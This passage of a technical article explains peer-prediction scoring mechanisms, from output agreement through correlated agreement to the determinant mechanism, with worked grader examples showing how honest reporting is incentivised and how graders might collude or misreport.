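# Multi-task scoring mechanisms and strategic behaviour across evaluation items

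## Scoring answers when the truth cannot be checked

A multi-task scoring mechanism scores a person's answers to a batch of similar questions by comparing them with other people's answers, without an answer key. Economists and computer scientists have worked on such mechanisms since the early 2000s, mostly under the name *peer prediction*. They intended them for product reviews, image labelling by crowd workers, and online courses in which thousands of students grade one another's essays. More recently, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. In most of these settings, an expert could check a few answers at best, and some questions, such as whether a restaurant was pleasant, may have no correct answer.

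Suppose two graders read the same hundred essays and mark each one "pass" or "fail". Nobody knows the right marks. The school wants to pay the graders in a way that makes them read carefully and report what they think.

Each essay is a *task*, and the hundred essays together form a *batch*. A grader's private verdict after reading an essay is her *signal*, and the mark she hands in is her *report*. Her *strategy* is her rule for turning signals into reports. She might honestly report every verdict, soften her marks by tossing a coin for each essay that looked like a fail, or mark everything "pass" without reading anything. The last strategy is *uninformative* because her reports do not depend on her signals. The theory assumes that she wants to maximise her expected pay and has no other stake in the marks, so it excludes cases like a restaurant reviewer who wants to send business to a friend.

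### Proper scoring rules need an outcome

When the truth eventually comes out, proper scoring rules are a well-known solution. A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probabilities she believes, and *strictly proper* if no other statement does equally well.

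Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score penalises her by the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day). If she states 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Other rules that look just as natural do not make honesty the best strategy. If her score were the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores were better, she would expect 0.58 from stating 0.7 and 0.70 from stating that rain was certain.

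All of this arithmetic depends on somebody observing whether it rained. For the essays, no such observation ever arrives.

### Paying for agreement

If the school can't check the correct marks, it can compare the two graders' marks with each other and pay both graders a dollar whenever they match, a scheme known as *output agreement*. Suppose each grader judges an essay correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Since there are only two possible marks, they also match when both are wrong, so honest graders match on 68% of the essays. Two graders who always write "pass" without reading the essays match on all of them.

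Both graders always writing "pass" is also an *equilibrium*, because if one grader does it, the other only loses by doing anything else. It is called an uninformative equilibrium because it gives the school no information.

Rewarding plain agreement can fail even when nobody colludes. Suppose 90 of the hundred essays deserve a pass. On average, the two honest graders both see a pass on 58 essays, both see a fail on 10, and split on the remaining 32. Each grader therefore sees a fail on 26 essays, and on 16 of those her colleague sees a pass. When she sees a fail, writing "pass" gives her a 62% chance of a match and writing "fail" only 38%, even though her colleague is honest. Graders who follow this incentive stop reporting fails, which are the verdicts the school most needs.

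Peer prediction began as a way to score answers when the truth cannot be checked. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed treating a second rater's report as the outcome. Each rater submits only her signal. The operator works out which forecast of the second rater's report that signal implies, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

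In the lopsided batch, a report of "fail" counts as a forecast that the colleague will write "fail" with probability 10/26, or 0.38, and a report of "pass" puts that probability at 16/74, or 0.22. A grader who has seen a fail believes this probability is 0.38. Under the Brier rule, her average penalty is 0.237 if she honestly reports "fail" and 0.265 if she switches to "pass", so she reports "fail".

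Two weaknesses remained. The operator has to know the joint distribution of signals to compute those forecasts. The uninformative equilibrium also remains. If both graders always write "pass", each is scored on a forecast that gives a 0.22 probability to something that never happens, and the penalty is only 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when both are honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, with two agents, two possible signals and a single task, any mechanism that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff.

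### What a batch adds

The school needs marks on many essays to tell whether two graders agree because both read the essays or because they would have agreed on anything. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed counting agreement on the same task only to the extent that it exceeds agreement between different tasks. Its payment scheme gives a bonus for same-task agreement and a penalty for agreement between different tasks, which the school measures by comparing, for example, one grader's mark on essay 12 with the other grader's mark on essay 57.

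| What both graders do | Agreement, same essay | Agreement, different essays | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, half the essays deserve a pass | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Report honestly, 90% deserve a pass | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always write "pass" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for each essay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the gain from blind agreement and makes it worthwhile to report a rare verdict truthfully. In the lopsided batch, a grader who sees a fail and reports it matches her colleague on that essay with probability 0.38. A "fail" would match on a random other essay with probability 0.26, so her report earns a surplus of 12 percentage points. If she writes "pass" instead, she matches with probability 0.62, but a "pass" would match on a random other essay with probability 0.74, which leaves a deficit of 12 percentage points.

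The excess from honest grading is much smaller in the lopsided batch, though, and Dasgupta and Ghosh note that it approaches zero as the share of essays deserving the same mark nears 100%. The school must then scale up the payments to cover the effort of reading.

### The standard assumptions

The comparison works because a different essay shows how often the graders would agree without looking at the essay in question. The theory requires three assumptions for this to hold.

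The tasks must be independent draws from one distribution. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) calls such tasks "a priori similar". The graders' signals on one essay are related to each other but independent of their signals on the next. The graders need not share tastes or even beliefs about the distribution, as long as they all consider the essays alike before reading them.

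Agents must also be unable to tell tasks apart except by their signals. In particular, they must not know which essays will count for the bonus and which for the penalty. Real essays differ in many ways that a grader can see at a glance, but Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in the literature assume there are no such differences. This assumption matters because graders could use the differences to score well without reading. Suppose both graders pass the longer half of the essays and fail the rest, unread. They agree on every essay, and on half of the pairs of different essays, so their excess is about 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest reading.

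The last assumption is that strategies are *task-independent*. A grader bases her mark for each essay only on her signal for that essay, and she uses the same rule for every essay in the batch. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) report in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that the multi-task literature always assumes the first condition and commonly assumes the second.

The usual defence of assuming that each grader applies a single rule to every essay is that the school can shuffle the essays separately for each grader. Shnayder and colleagues prove that shuffling makes this assumption harmless for a broad class of payments, those whose expected value is linear in the frequencies of the report pairs. Under these payments, a grader who changes her rule from essay to essay earns on average what she would earn by applying the average of her rules to every essay.

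But a grader who has read all the essays in shuffled order still knows that seventy of them struck her as bad, and can adjust her marks accordingly. Such a strategy is *batch-dependent*, and it need not be devious. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) points out that students often receive all their peer-grading assignments at once, as conference reviewers do their papers, and may naturally calibrate, for instance by making sure not to reject everything.

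The later cases break these assumptions one by one.

### Grades of truthfulness

Designers distinguish several guarantees, and most of the disputes in this field are about which of them a mechanism really has.

A mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is a best response when everybody else is honest. This condition is weak on its own, since a flat fee of one dollar per essay satisfies it: no report pays better than the honest one. A scheme can also satisfy it while having another equilibrium in which uninformative reports pay well.

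A mechanism is *informed truthful* if no combination of strategies scores higher than universal honesty and uninformative strategies score strictly lower. Other informative strategies may tie with honesty. Shnayder and colleagues introduced the notion to encourage effort. A grader should always do worse by skipping the essay, and once she has read it, she should gain nothing by misreporting her judgement.

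A *dominantly truthful* mechanism makes honesty a best response whatever the other agents do, though the guarantee always holds only for some class of strategies. In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), for example, it covers "memoryless" strategies, another name for task-independent ones.

Kong notes that dominant truthfulness does not imply informed truthfulness, although it sounds like the stronger property. Honesty may be each grader's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they departed from it together, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

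Finally, a mechanism is *detail-free* if the operator can run it without knowing beforehand how the agents' signals are distributed. The original peer-prediction method requires that knowledge. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment comes close to being detail-free because, with two possible marks, it requires little more than graders who do better than guessing.

If both graders swap the labels, writing "fail" for every pass and "pass" for every fail, their marks match exactly as often as before. The operator of a detail-free mechanism, who knows nothing about the distribution, cannot distinguish them from honest graders facing a batch with the opposite mix. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that no truthful detail-free mechanism can reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling.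 Strict guarantees in this literature therefore usually make an exception for relabellings. This seems a minor loss in practice, because graders must coordinate to swap labels and gain no extra reward by doing so.

### Why garbling does not pay

Kong and Schoenebeck also gave the field its common explanation of why comparisons between reports can reward honesty. It rests on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one random quantity tells about another. The measure is zero when the two are independent. Claude Shannon's original version compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability the pair would have if the two were unrelated:

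MI(X; Y) = Σ Pr[x, y] · log( Pr[x, y] / (Pr[x] · Pr[y]) )

Let X be one grader's signal and Y her colleague's report on the same essay. Any task-independent strategy M turns X into a report M(X), perhaps with the help of a coin. The *data processing inequality* then states:

MI(M(X); Y) ≤ MI(X; Y)

A grader cannot make her report depend more on her colleague's by garbling her own signal. In the batch where half the essays deserve a pass, one grader might soften her marks by passing half of the essays that looked like fails to her. The mutual information between the two sets of marks would then fall from about 0.096 bits per essay to 0.032. The excess agreement from the table would also fall, from 0.18 to 0.09.

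If the school could pay each grader the mutual information between her reports and her colleague's, truthful reporting would be a dominant strategy. The colleague's strategy affects only Y, and for every Y, a grader maximizes her payment by reporting X unchanged. Both graders would also earn the most when both are honest, since garbling by either lowers the payment to both.

The school cannot do this exactly, because mutual information is a property of a distribution and the school sees only a finite set of marks. It needs an unbiased estimator, which is a formula whose average over possible sets of marks equals the mutual information. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that Shannon mutual information has no such estimator for any finite number of tasks. Much of the design work has therefore gone into other measures that obey the same inequality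 and are easier to estimate.

The inequality also requires that, given the grader's own signal, her report carry no further information about her colleague's. A private coin toss meets this condition, but marking by length does not if the colleague also marks by length. The two graders have then replaced their verdicts with a different signal, and the inequality does not limit how closely their reports match. If a grader sets her marks by looking over the whole pile, the inequality still holds between the two graders' complete piles of marks, but the school computes its payment from an estimate that wrongly treats the marks on different essays as independent draws.

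## Correlated agreement: rewarding agreement beyond chance

Excess agreement is the difference between two long-run rates, and a school with a limited number of marks cannot observe either exactly. For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a payment that needs only four marks on three essays and equals excess agreement on average. Several later mechanisms keep its structure and change only what counts as a match.

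### One bonus essay, two penalty essays

To pay a grader for one essay, the school compares her marks with a colleague's in two steps:

1. It takes an essay that both of them marked, the *bonus task*. If their marks match, she earns one point.
2. It takes a second essay that she marked and a third essay that he marked, the *penalty tasks*. If her mark on the second matches his mark on the third, she loses one point.

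Suppose both graders pass essay 12, she fails essay 30, and he passes essay 57. She earns a point for agreeing with him on essay 12, and keeps it because her grade on essay 30 differs from his on essay 57. If she had passed essay 30 too, she would have lost the point. Two graders who pass everything therefore earn 1 − 1 = 0 on every essay. A single payment can be negative, but the school can add one point to every payment without changing anyone's incentives.

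The two penalty marks must come from different essays. If both came from the same essay, honest graders would match on it as often as on the bonus essay and would earn nothing on average.

For honest graders with a balanced batch, the expected payment is the excess of 0.18 from the earlier table. More generally, if a grader is right with probability *p*, her colleague is right with probability *q*, and a share *h* of the essays deserves a pass, she expects

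2 · (2p − 1) · (2q − 1) · h · (1 − h)

points. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula for equally accurate graders lacks the leading 2, which makes no difference to their argument.) Careful reading pays: if she raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%, her expected payment rises from 0.18 to 0.24. If she tosses a coin, *p* is 0.5 and she expects nothing.

Her expected score is also zero if her colleague tosses a coin, however carefully she reads. Everyone guessing is therefore still an equilibrium, although it earns zero on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose mixing in some trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, whom the school need not pay or treat differently. Suppose an assistant who is right 80% of the time provides the comparison for one essay in twenty, and everybody else guesses. Careful reading then earns an expected 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 points per essay, while guessing still earns zero.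 This is enough to stop everyone guessing from being an equilibrium if reading takes no effort. If reading does take effort, then to motivate it each point must be worth twenty times as much as it would if her colleagues read carefully.

The school also has to use each mark in penalties exactly as often as in bonuses. Suppose 90% of the essays deserve a pass and a grader knows that her mark on essay 12 will never count in a penalty. She has a 68% chance of matching her colleague on that essay if she reads it and marks it honestly, but a 74% chance if she writes "pass" without reading it, because he passes 74% of all essays. The school can prevent this by using her mark on essay 2 in the penalty for essay 1, her mark on essay 3 in the penalty for essay 2, and so on, with her mark on essay 1 used in the penalty for the last essay.

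Graders can also cheat by using the order of the essays. Suppose both write "pass" on every odd-numbered essay and "fail" on every even-numbered one. In a batch of 100, they agree on every essay and on 49 out of 99 pairs of different essays, so they earn about 0.5 points per essay without reading them, while honest graders earn 0.18. If the school shuffles the essays separately for each grader, the same essay may be odd-numbered for one and even-numbered for the other. On average, they then agree on half of the shared essays and half of the pairs of different essays, so their expected score is zero.

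### When near misses count as evidence

When a task has more than two possible answers, as many do, plain matching can reward people for being vague. Suppose two people label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard", and sometimes confuse apes with monkeys. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the probability that the first person sees the row's animal and the second sees the column's animal in the same photograph. The number in brackets is that probability minus the probability of the same pair on two different photographs.

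| She sees | He sees an ape | He sees a monkey | He sees a leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ape | 0.12 (+0.08) | 0.06 (+0.02) | 0.02 (−0.10) |
| A monkey | 0.06 (+0.02) | 0.12 (+0.08) | 0.02 (−0.10) |
| A leopard | 0.02 (−0.10) | 0.02 (−0.10) | 0.56 (+0.20) |

The bracketed numbers form what Shnayder and colleagues call the *Delta matrix*:

Δ(i, j) = Pr[she sees i, he sees j] − Pr[she sees i] · Pr[he sees j]

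A positive entry means the two signals occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. Each row and column sums to zero because its joint probabilities add up to the same total as the corresponding products of marginal probabilities.

If the school pays for plain matches, honest labellers earn the sum of the three diagonal entries, 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.36 points. If both call every ape a monkey, they also match when one sees an ape and the other a monkey, which adds 0.02 + 0.02 and raises their payment to 0.40. Honesty is still a best response to honesty, but the two labellers can earn more by both ignoring a distinction that the school wanted.

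Shnayder and colleagues prove that if every pair of different signals has a negative entry in the Delta matrix, plain matching rewards honesty more than any other strategy except a shared relabelling. They call such a world *categorical*. When the matrix is symmetric, the guarantee holds only in categorical worlds. To see how often real tasks are categorical, they estimated Delta matrices for 104 peer-assessment questions from 17 online courses, using 325,523 assessments. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of those with four or five. Neighbouring scores tended to occur together, so one student was more likely to give a 3 out of 5 when another had given a 2. The estimates come from students' reports, so they describe the students' true signals only to the extent that the reports were honest.

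### Scoring by the sign of the Delta matrix

The *correlated agreement* (CA) mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues keeps the bonus task and the two penalty tasks but counts two reports as a match if their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. The score S(i, j) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the payment is the score on the bonus task minus the score on the penalty tasks. In the photograph example, "ape" now matches "monkey", while "leopard" matches only itself. The school needs to know only the signs of the matrix entries.

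To see why honesty does best, suppose she reports F(i) when she sees i, and he reports G(j) when he sees j. On the bonus task, the pair (i, j) occurs with its joint probability and earns S(F(i), G(j)). On the penalty tasks, it occurs with the product of the separate probabilities and costs the same amount. Her expected payment is therefore

Σ Δ(i, j) · S(F(i), G(j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of signals. Every score is either 0 or 1, so a choice of strategies can only determine which entries of the matrix enter the sum. The sum is largest when it contains all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. Honest reports achieve exactly this, because S(i, j) is 1 precisely where Δ(i, j) is positive. Randomising cannot help, since it only averages over strategies that all obey the same limit.

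A labeller who always gives the same answer has an expected payment of zero. Her expected payment is a sum of entries from the Delta matrix. Because her report fixes one row of the score matrix, the sum includes either all or none of the Delta column for each signal her colleague might receive, and every column sums to zero. Honest labellers expect a positive payment unless their signals are unrelated. CA is therefore informed truthful for every distribution of signals, as long as strategies are task-independent.

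CA does not always score honesty strictly higher than other strategies. In the photograph example, honest labellers now score 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.40, and so do labellers who call every ape a monkey. The rows for "ape" and "monkey" have the same signs, so CA scores the two labels identically. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals *clustered* and found them in roughly half of their 104 questions.

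No other choice of scores can do better in the photograph example. For honesty to beat the strategy in which only one labeller swaps "ape" and "monkey", the scores must satisfy

S(ape, ape) + S(monkey, monkey) > S(ape, monkey) + S(monkey, ape).

Call the difference between the two sides D. Suppose both labellers use "ape" for either animal, or both use "monkey" for either. The average payment from these two arrangements exceeds the honest payment by 0.02 × D, so at least one of them pays more than honesty. A school that rewards people for telling apes from monkeys therefore also gives them a reason to agree not to distinguish the two. CA sets D to zero, which removes both that incentive and the reward. Shnayder and colleagues prove the same impossibility for a family of Delta matrices of this shape.

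The result is different when only neighbouring scores occur together more often than chance. On a five-point scale, CA then counts a 1 as matching a 1 or a 2, and a 2 as matching a 1, a 2 or a 3. No two rows have the same signs, so the grades are not interchangeable. A grader who reports every 1 as a 2 also matches 3s, which she should not, and loses money on average.

### A distance from independence

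The payment to honest labellers under CA has a simple meaning in information theory. Like Shannon's mutual information, it measures how far two signals are from being unrelated. Kong and Schoenebeck show that several such measures obey the data processing inequality. One of them is *total variation distance*, for which they add up the absolute differences between the actual probability of each pair and its probability by chance:

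Σ | Pr[i, j] − Pr[i] · Pr[j] |

These are the absolute values of the entries of the Delta matrix. Since the positive and negative entries balance, the positive ones make up half of the total. Honest labellers under CA therefore earn exactly half of Kong and Schoenebeck's measure: 0.40 out of 0.80 in the photograph example. (Many textbooks put the factor of one half into the definition, in which case the two are equal.)

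The distance also measures how well an outsider could tell real agreement from coincidence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she sees two labels from the same photograph or from two different ones. If she guesses "same" whenever the pair has a positive entry, she is right with probability 0.5 + 0.40/2 = 70%. For the honest essay graders who earn 0.18, she would be right 59% of the time.

Total variation also explains the ties. When a labeller merges two signals, she adds their entries in the Delta matrix. The sum of the absolute values stays the same if the entries have the same sign, but falls if they have opposite signs, because they partly cancel. Shannon's measure is more sensitive because it also depends on differences between cells with the same sign.

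Kong and Schoenebeck's own mechanism, which assumes a very large number of tasks, measures whatever dependence appears in the reports and makes honesty a dominant strategy. CA with a fixed score matrix does neither. For example, an honest essay grader whose colleague swaps "pass" and "fail" expects −0.18 points, but she could earn 0.18 by swapping as well.

### Looking at the other essays first

All of these guarantees assume task-independent strategies. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) drops that assumption and lets a grader read the whole batch before marking anything. The paper shows that she can then gain by misreporting, even if her colleague is honest and the school has shuffled the essays.

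They found such cases by generating random distributions with three signals and searching through all possible reports. A small example can be checked by hand. Suppose the grades low, middle and high are equally likely, and her colleague's grade depends on hers as follows:

| Her grade | He gives "low" | He gives "middle" | He gives "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
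| High | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

He gives each grade a third of the time overall. Only the diagonal entries exceed one third, so the Delta matrix is positive only there, and CA simply rewards matching grades.

Both graders read the same two essays. The school picks one essay at random as the bonus essay and compares the two graders' marks on it. For the penalty, it compares her mark on the bonus essay with his mark on the other essay. This slightly simplifies the usual rule, since it uses her mark on the bonus essay twice.

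She finds essay A low and essay B middling. Her chances of a match are:

| Bonus essay | Her report on it | Match on the bonus essay | Match on the other essay | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | High | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each essay is the bonus essay half the time. If she reports honestly, she expects (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20 points. If she calls the middling essay high, she expects (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. Exaggerating lowers her chance of matching on essay B by 0.1, but it lowers the risk of an accidental match with his mark on essay A by 0.2. She has read essay A and knows he is unlikely to have called it high.

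The problem remains even when no mark is used twice. If both graders read the same essays and the school draws two different penalty essays at random, her expected payment for each essay, given what she has read, is still the chance that her report matches his mark on that essay, minus the average chance that it would match his mark on one of the others. In this example, calling a middling essay high raises her expected payment whenever the low essays among the others outnumber the high ones by more than four to one.

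With two essays, one of them middling, the other is low or high two thirds of the time, and she then gains by reporting the middling essay at the opposite end of the scale from the other one. With ten essays, she has a reason to misreport about 14% of her middling ones. With a hundred, a batch lopsided enough to give her a reason almost never occurs. The penalty is meant to measure how often a report would match by chance, but in a small batch that rate depends heavily on the particular essays, which she has already seen.

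With only two possible marks, the grader has no such opportunity, because the expected points for "fail" on any essay are exactly the negative of those for "pass". If she thought an essay deserved a pass, her colleague is at least as likely to have passed it as any other essay in the batch, so "pass" never has a negative expected payment. The same holds for "fail". A longer version of the paper by Zhang and Schoenebeck confirms that honesty remains optimal with two signals. A single grader therefore cannot gain from this kind of manipulation under Dasgupta and Ghosh's original payment.

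### Comparing with an essay she has not read

Zhang and Schoenebeck's repair is to draw the comparison essay from those that the scored grader has never seen. They call it the *joint-disjoint framework*:

1. The school shuffles each grader's essays separately.
2. It picks a *joint* essay at random from those that both graders marked, and a *disjoint* essay from those that only her colleague marked.
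3. It pays her the score for her mark and his mark on the joint essay, minus the score for her mark on the joint essay and his mark on the disjoint one.

To see why honesty returns, suppose her colleague is honest and she saw signal i on the joint essay. The essays are independent, so what she saw on her other essays tells her nothing about his mark on the joint one. It also tells her nothing about the disjoint essay, which she has not read, so his mark there has its ordinary long-run distribution. If she reports r, she therefore expects

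Σ ( Pr[he reports k, given i] − Pr[he reports k] ) · S(r, k) = Σ Δ(i, k) · S(r, k) / Pr[i],

where the sums run over his possible reports k. Her other signals appear nowhere in this expression. With CA's scores, the report r = i collects all the positive terms and none of the negative ones, so no other report can do better.

In the example, a grader with a middling essay now expects 0.4 − 0.333 = 0.067 points if she calls it middle, and 0.3 − 0.333 = −0.033 if she calls it high. These expected scores don't depend on how bad her other essay was.

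Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that the same change works for any truthful mechanism that subtracts a penalty score from a bonus score in this way. They call the result *omni-truthful*, meaning that when others are honest, honesty is a best response among all strategies, including batch-dependent ones. Expected payments against task-independent strategies don't change, so the earlier guarantees still hold. The main practical requirement is that her colleague has marked something she has not. This is easy to arrange when each student grades a few essays from a large pool, but impossible when every committee member reads every submission.

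The proof still relies on the other standard assumptions about the essays. It does not cover batches that mix different kinds of task, and Zhang and Schoenebeck leave correlated tasks as an open problem. Batch-dependent play under Kong's determinant payment needs a separate analysis because that payment does not consist of one bonus and one penalty.

### Two graders who both exaggerate

The repair keeps a single grader from gaining by cheating alone, but it does not guarantee that honesty earns a higher reward than any strategy two graders could use together. One grader has not read the disjoint essay, but her colleague has, and he can make his mark on one essay depend on his mark on the other.

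The three-grade example shows the problem. Two graders each read two essays, one of which they share. Suppose both exaggerate contrasts by reporting a middling essay as "high" if their other essay looked low, and as "low" if it looked high. They report everything else honestly.

When her colleague finds the joint essay low and the disjoint one middling or high, he reports "low" for the joint essay and "high" for the disjoint one. In these cases she reports "low" on the joint essay with probability 0.7 and "high" with probability 0.2, so her expected payment is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points. The same is true, with the grades reversed, when he finds the joint essay high and the disjoint one middling or low. In all other cases her expected payment is zero. The cases worth 0.5 points make up four of the nine equally likely combinations, so overall she expects 4/9 × 0.5 = 0.222 points, compared with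 0.20 when both are honest.

Both graders exaggerating is also an equilibrium. If her colleague exaggerates, a grader gets the same score for any report on a middling essay, so she loses nothing by exaggerating too. CA in the joint-disjoint framework is therefore omni-truthful but not informed truthful once both graders can use batch-dependent strategies.

Zhang and Schoenebeck's *matching agreement* (MA) mechanism closes this gap. It uses the same joint and disjoint essays but changes the score. Let i be her report on the joint essay, j his report on the joint essay and k his report on the disjoint one. The school computes

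Γ(i, j, k) = Pr[i, j] · Pr[k] − Pr[i, k] · Pr[j]

and pays her 1 point if the result is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The first product is the probability of seeing these three grades in the arrangement that actually occurred. The second is their probability if his two grades had been the other way round. She earns a point when her report fits his mark on the joint essay better than his mark on the essay she never read.

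The proof pairs each case with its mirror image. Suppose she sees i on the joint essay, while he sees j there and k on the disjoint essay. In the mirror case, he sees k on the joint essay and j on the disjoint one. Because of the shuffling, he can tell the two essays apart only by what he saw, so his two reports trade places and her payment changes sign. Together, the two cases contribute Γ(i, j, k) times a payment between −1 and 1, which is at most the absolute value of Γ(i, j, k). Honest reports achieve this maximum for every combination of signals, so no strategies can earn more, however the graders use their batches. If either grader ignores what she or he saw, the contributions cancel and the expected payment is zero.

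CA's payment also changes sign when his two reports are swapped, so it has the same upper limit, but honest reports do not reach it. Suppose she reports "high", while he reports "middle" on the joint essay and "low" on the disjoint one. Neither of his reports matches hers exactly, so CA pays nothing. MA pays her a point because, when she sees a high essay, he is three times as likely to report "middle" as "low". Under CA, two graders who both exaggerate turn some of these unpaid close reports into exact matches, which are paid.

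The table shows her expected payment under both scores, with the joint-disjoint choice of essays throughout.

| What the graders do | CA score | MA score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| She exaggerates, he is honest | 0.178 | 0.230 |
| She is honest, he exaggerates | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Under MA, she receives the highest payment in the table when both graders are honest. But the school must know more than the signs of the Delta matrix, because it has to rank his possible grades by how strongly each is associated with hers.

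### Learning the scores from the reports

A school that does not know how its graders' signals are related can estimate the score matrix from their marks. The graders could then try to manipulate the matrix, because their marks influence the rule that determines their pay. Shnayder and colleagues split the batch in half and score each half with the matrix estimated from the other, so that no mark affects the matrix used to score its own half.

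Graders gain nothing by misreporting throughout the batch to produce a more generous score matrix. Under CA, the expected payment is a sum of entries of the true Delta matrix, and the score matrix and the graders' strategies only determine which entries are included. Even if graders could choose any matrix of zeros and ones, they could earn at most the sum of the positive entries, which is what honest graders earn under the correct matrix. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove the corresponding result for MA.

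But when the Delta matrix is estimated, a grader can earn points for systematically wrong answers. Suppose one grader swaps "pass" and "fail" while her colleague is honest. Under a fixed rule that rewards identical answers, her expected score is −0.18. If the school instead estimates a Delta matrix for the two of them, it finds that her "pass" usually goes with his "fail" and counts that pair as a match. Her expected score is then 0.18.

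Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, demonstrate this weakness in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In their experiment, each participant reported whether its local training would push each of the model's parameters up or down. One malicious participant flipped the signs in its reports, which made the shared model less accurate, but CA still paid it in full. When they instead fixed the score in advance as plain matching, which makes the payment the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, the malicious participant received less than the others. This works only if the signals are categorical and most participants are honest, since a majority that flipped its answers would make the honest participants look malicious.

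Estimation also requires a large batch. For *n* possible signals, Shnayder and colleagues show that a number of tasks of the order of

n³ · log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no combination of task-independent strategies earns more than ε above honesty and that uninformative strategies earn strictly less. Zhang and Schoenebeck obtain the same order for MA with batch-dependent strategies included, so the stronger guarantee costs nothing extra by this measure.

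The expression leaves out a constant factor, but it gives a sense of scale. With three grades, a tolerance of 0.05 points and 95% confidence, it comes to about 32,000 tasks. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Some of this number comes from loose bounds in the proofs. In the proof for MA, the n³ appears because Zhang and Schoenebeck require a more precise estimate of each grade's frequency than the argument needs. Summing the errors more tightly would replace n³ with n². That would still leave about 11,000 tasks, far more than the hundred essays two graders might share.

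## The determinant mechanism: strong guarantees from few tasks

Correlated agreement needs thousands of essays if the school has to learn the score matrix from the marks. Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism uses no score matrix, needs only four essays for pass/fail marks, and has exact guarantees. It pays for the whole batch at once, using a quantity Kong calls *determinant mutual information* (DMI).

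### Two tables and a product

Two graders have marked the same essays "pass" or "fail". To pay one of them, the school takes four steps:

1. It divides the essays into two halves.
2. For each half, it counts the essays that both graders passed, that both failed, that only she passed and that only he passed.
3. It computes each half's determinant: (both passed × both failed) − (only she passed × only he passed).
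4. It multiplies the two determinants and pays her the result.

If she has several colleagues, she receives the sum of her payments with each of them. Here is a batch of four:

| Essay | Half | Her mark | His mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | First | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | Second | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | Second | Pass | Pass |

Each half contains one essay that both passed and one that both failed, so each determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, and she earns 1 × 1 = 1 point. If he had failed essay 4 as well, the second determinant would be 0 and she would earn nothing. If he had passed essay 3 and failed essay 4, the second determinant would be −1 and she would lose a point. With four essays, her score can only be 1, 0 or −1.

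A determinant is negative when the graders tend to disagree, but the product of two negative determinants is positive. In Kong's example, two people mostly disagree on eleven yes-or-no questions. Their determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. An honest grader therefore loses nothing if her colleague swaps "pass" and "fail", though she would lose out under a fixed rule that rewards identical marks.

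### What the payment measures

Let U be the table of probabilities for each pair of marks on one essay. With two essays in a half, the determinant is 1 if both graders pass one essay and both fail the other, which has probability 2 · Pr[both pass] · Pr[both fail]. It is −1 if only she passes one essay and only he passes the other. Its average is therefore 2 · det U. For the honest graders with a balanced batch, who are each right 80% of the time, this is

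2 · (0.34 · 0.34 − 0.16 · 0.16) = 0.18,

the same as their excess agreement. The two halves contain different essays, so their determinants are independent and the average product is the product of the averages. She expects 0.18² = 0.0324 points.

The school needs two halves because it would otherwise pay graders for chance variation. If it squared the determinant from a single pair of essays, graders who tossed coins would average 0.25 points and honest graders only 0.28. Using separate halves lowers the coin-tossers' average to zero.

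The same calculation works for larger batches and more answers. If a half contains N essays and there are C possible answers, the determinant of its count table averages

N · (N − 1) · … · (N − C + 1) · det U,

because every term in the determinant combines C different essays. With fewer than C essays, some row of the table is empty and the determinant is always zero. Each half therefore needs at least C essays, and the batch needs 2C.

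Garbling reduces the payment because determinants multiply. If a matrix S describes how a grader turns signals into reports, the table of reports is S · U, and
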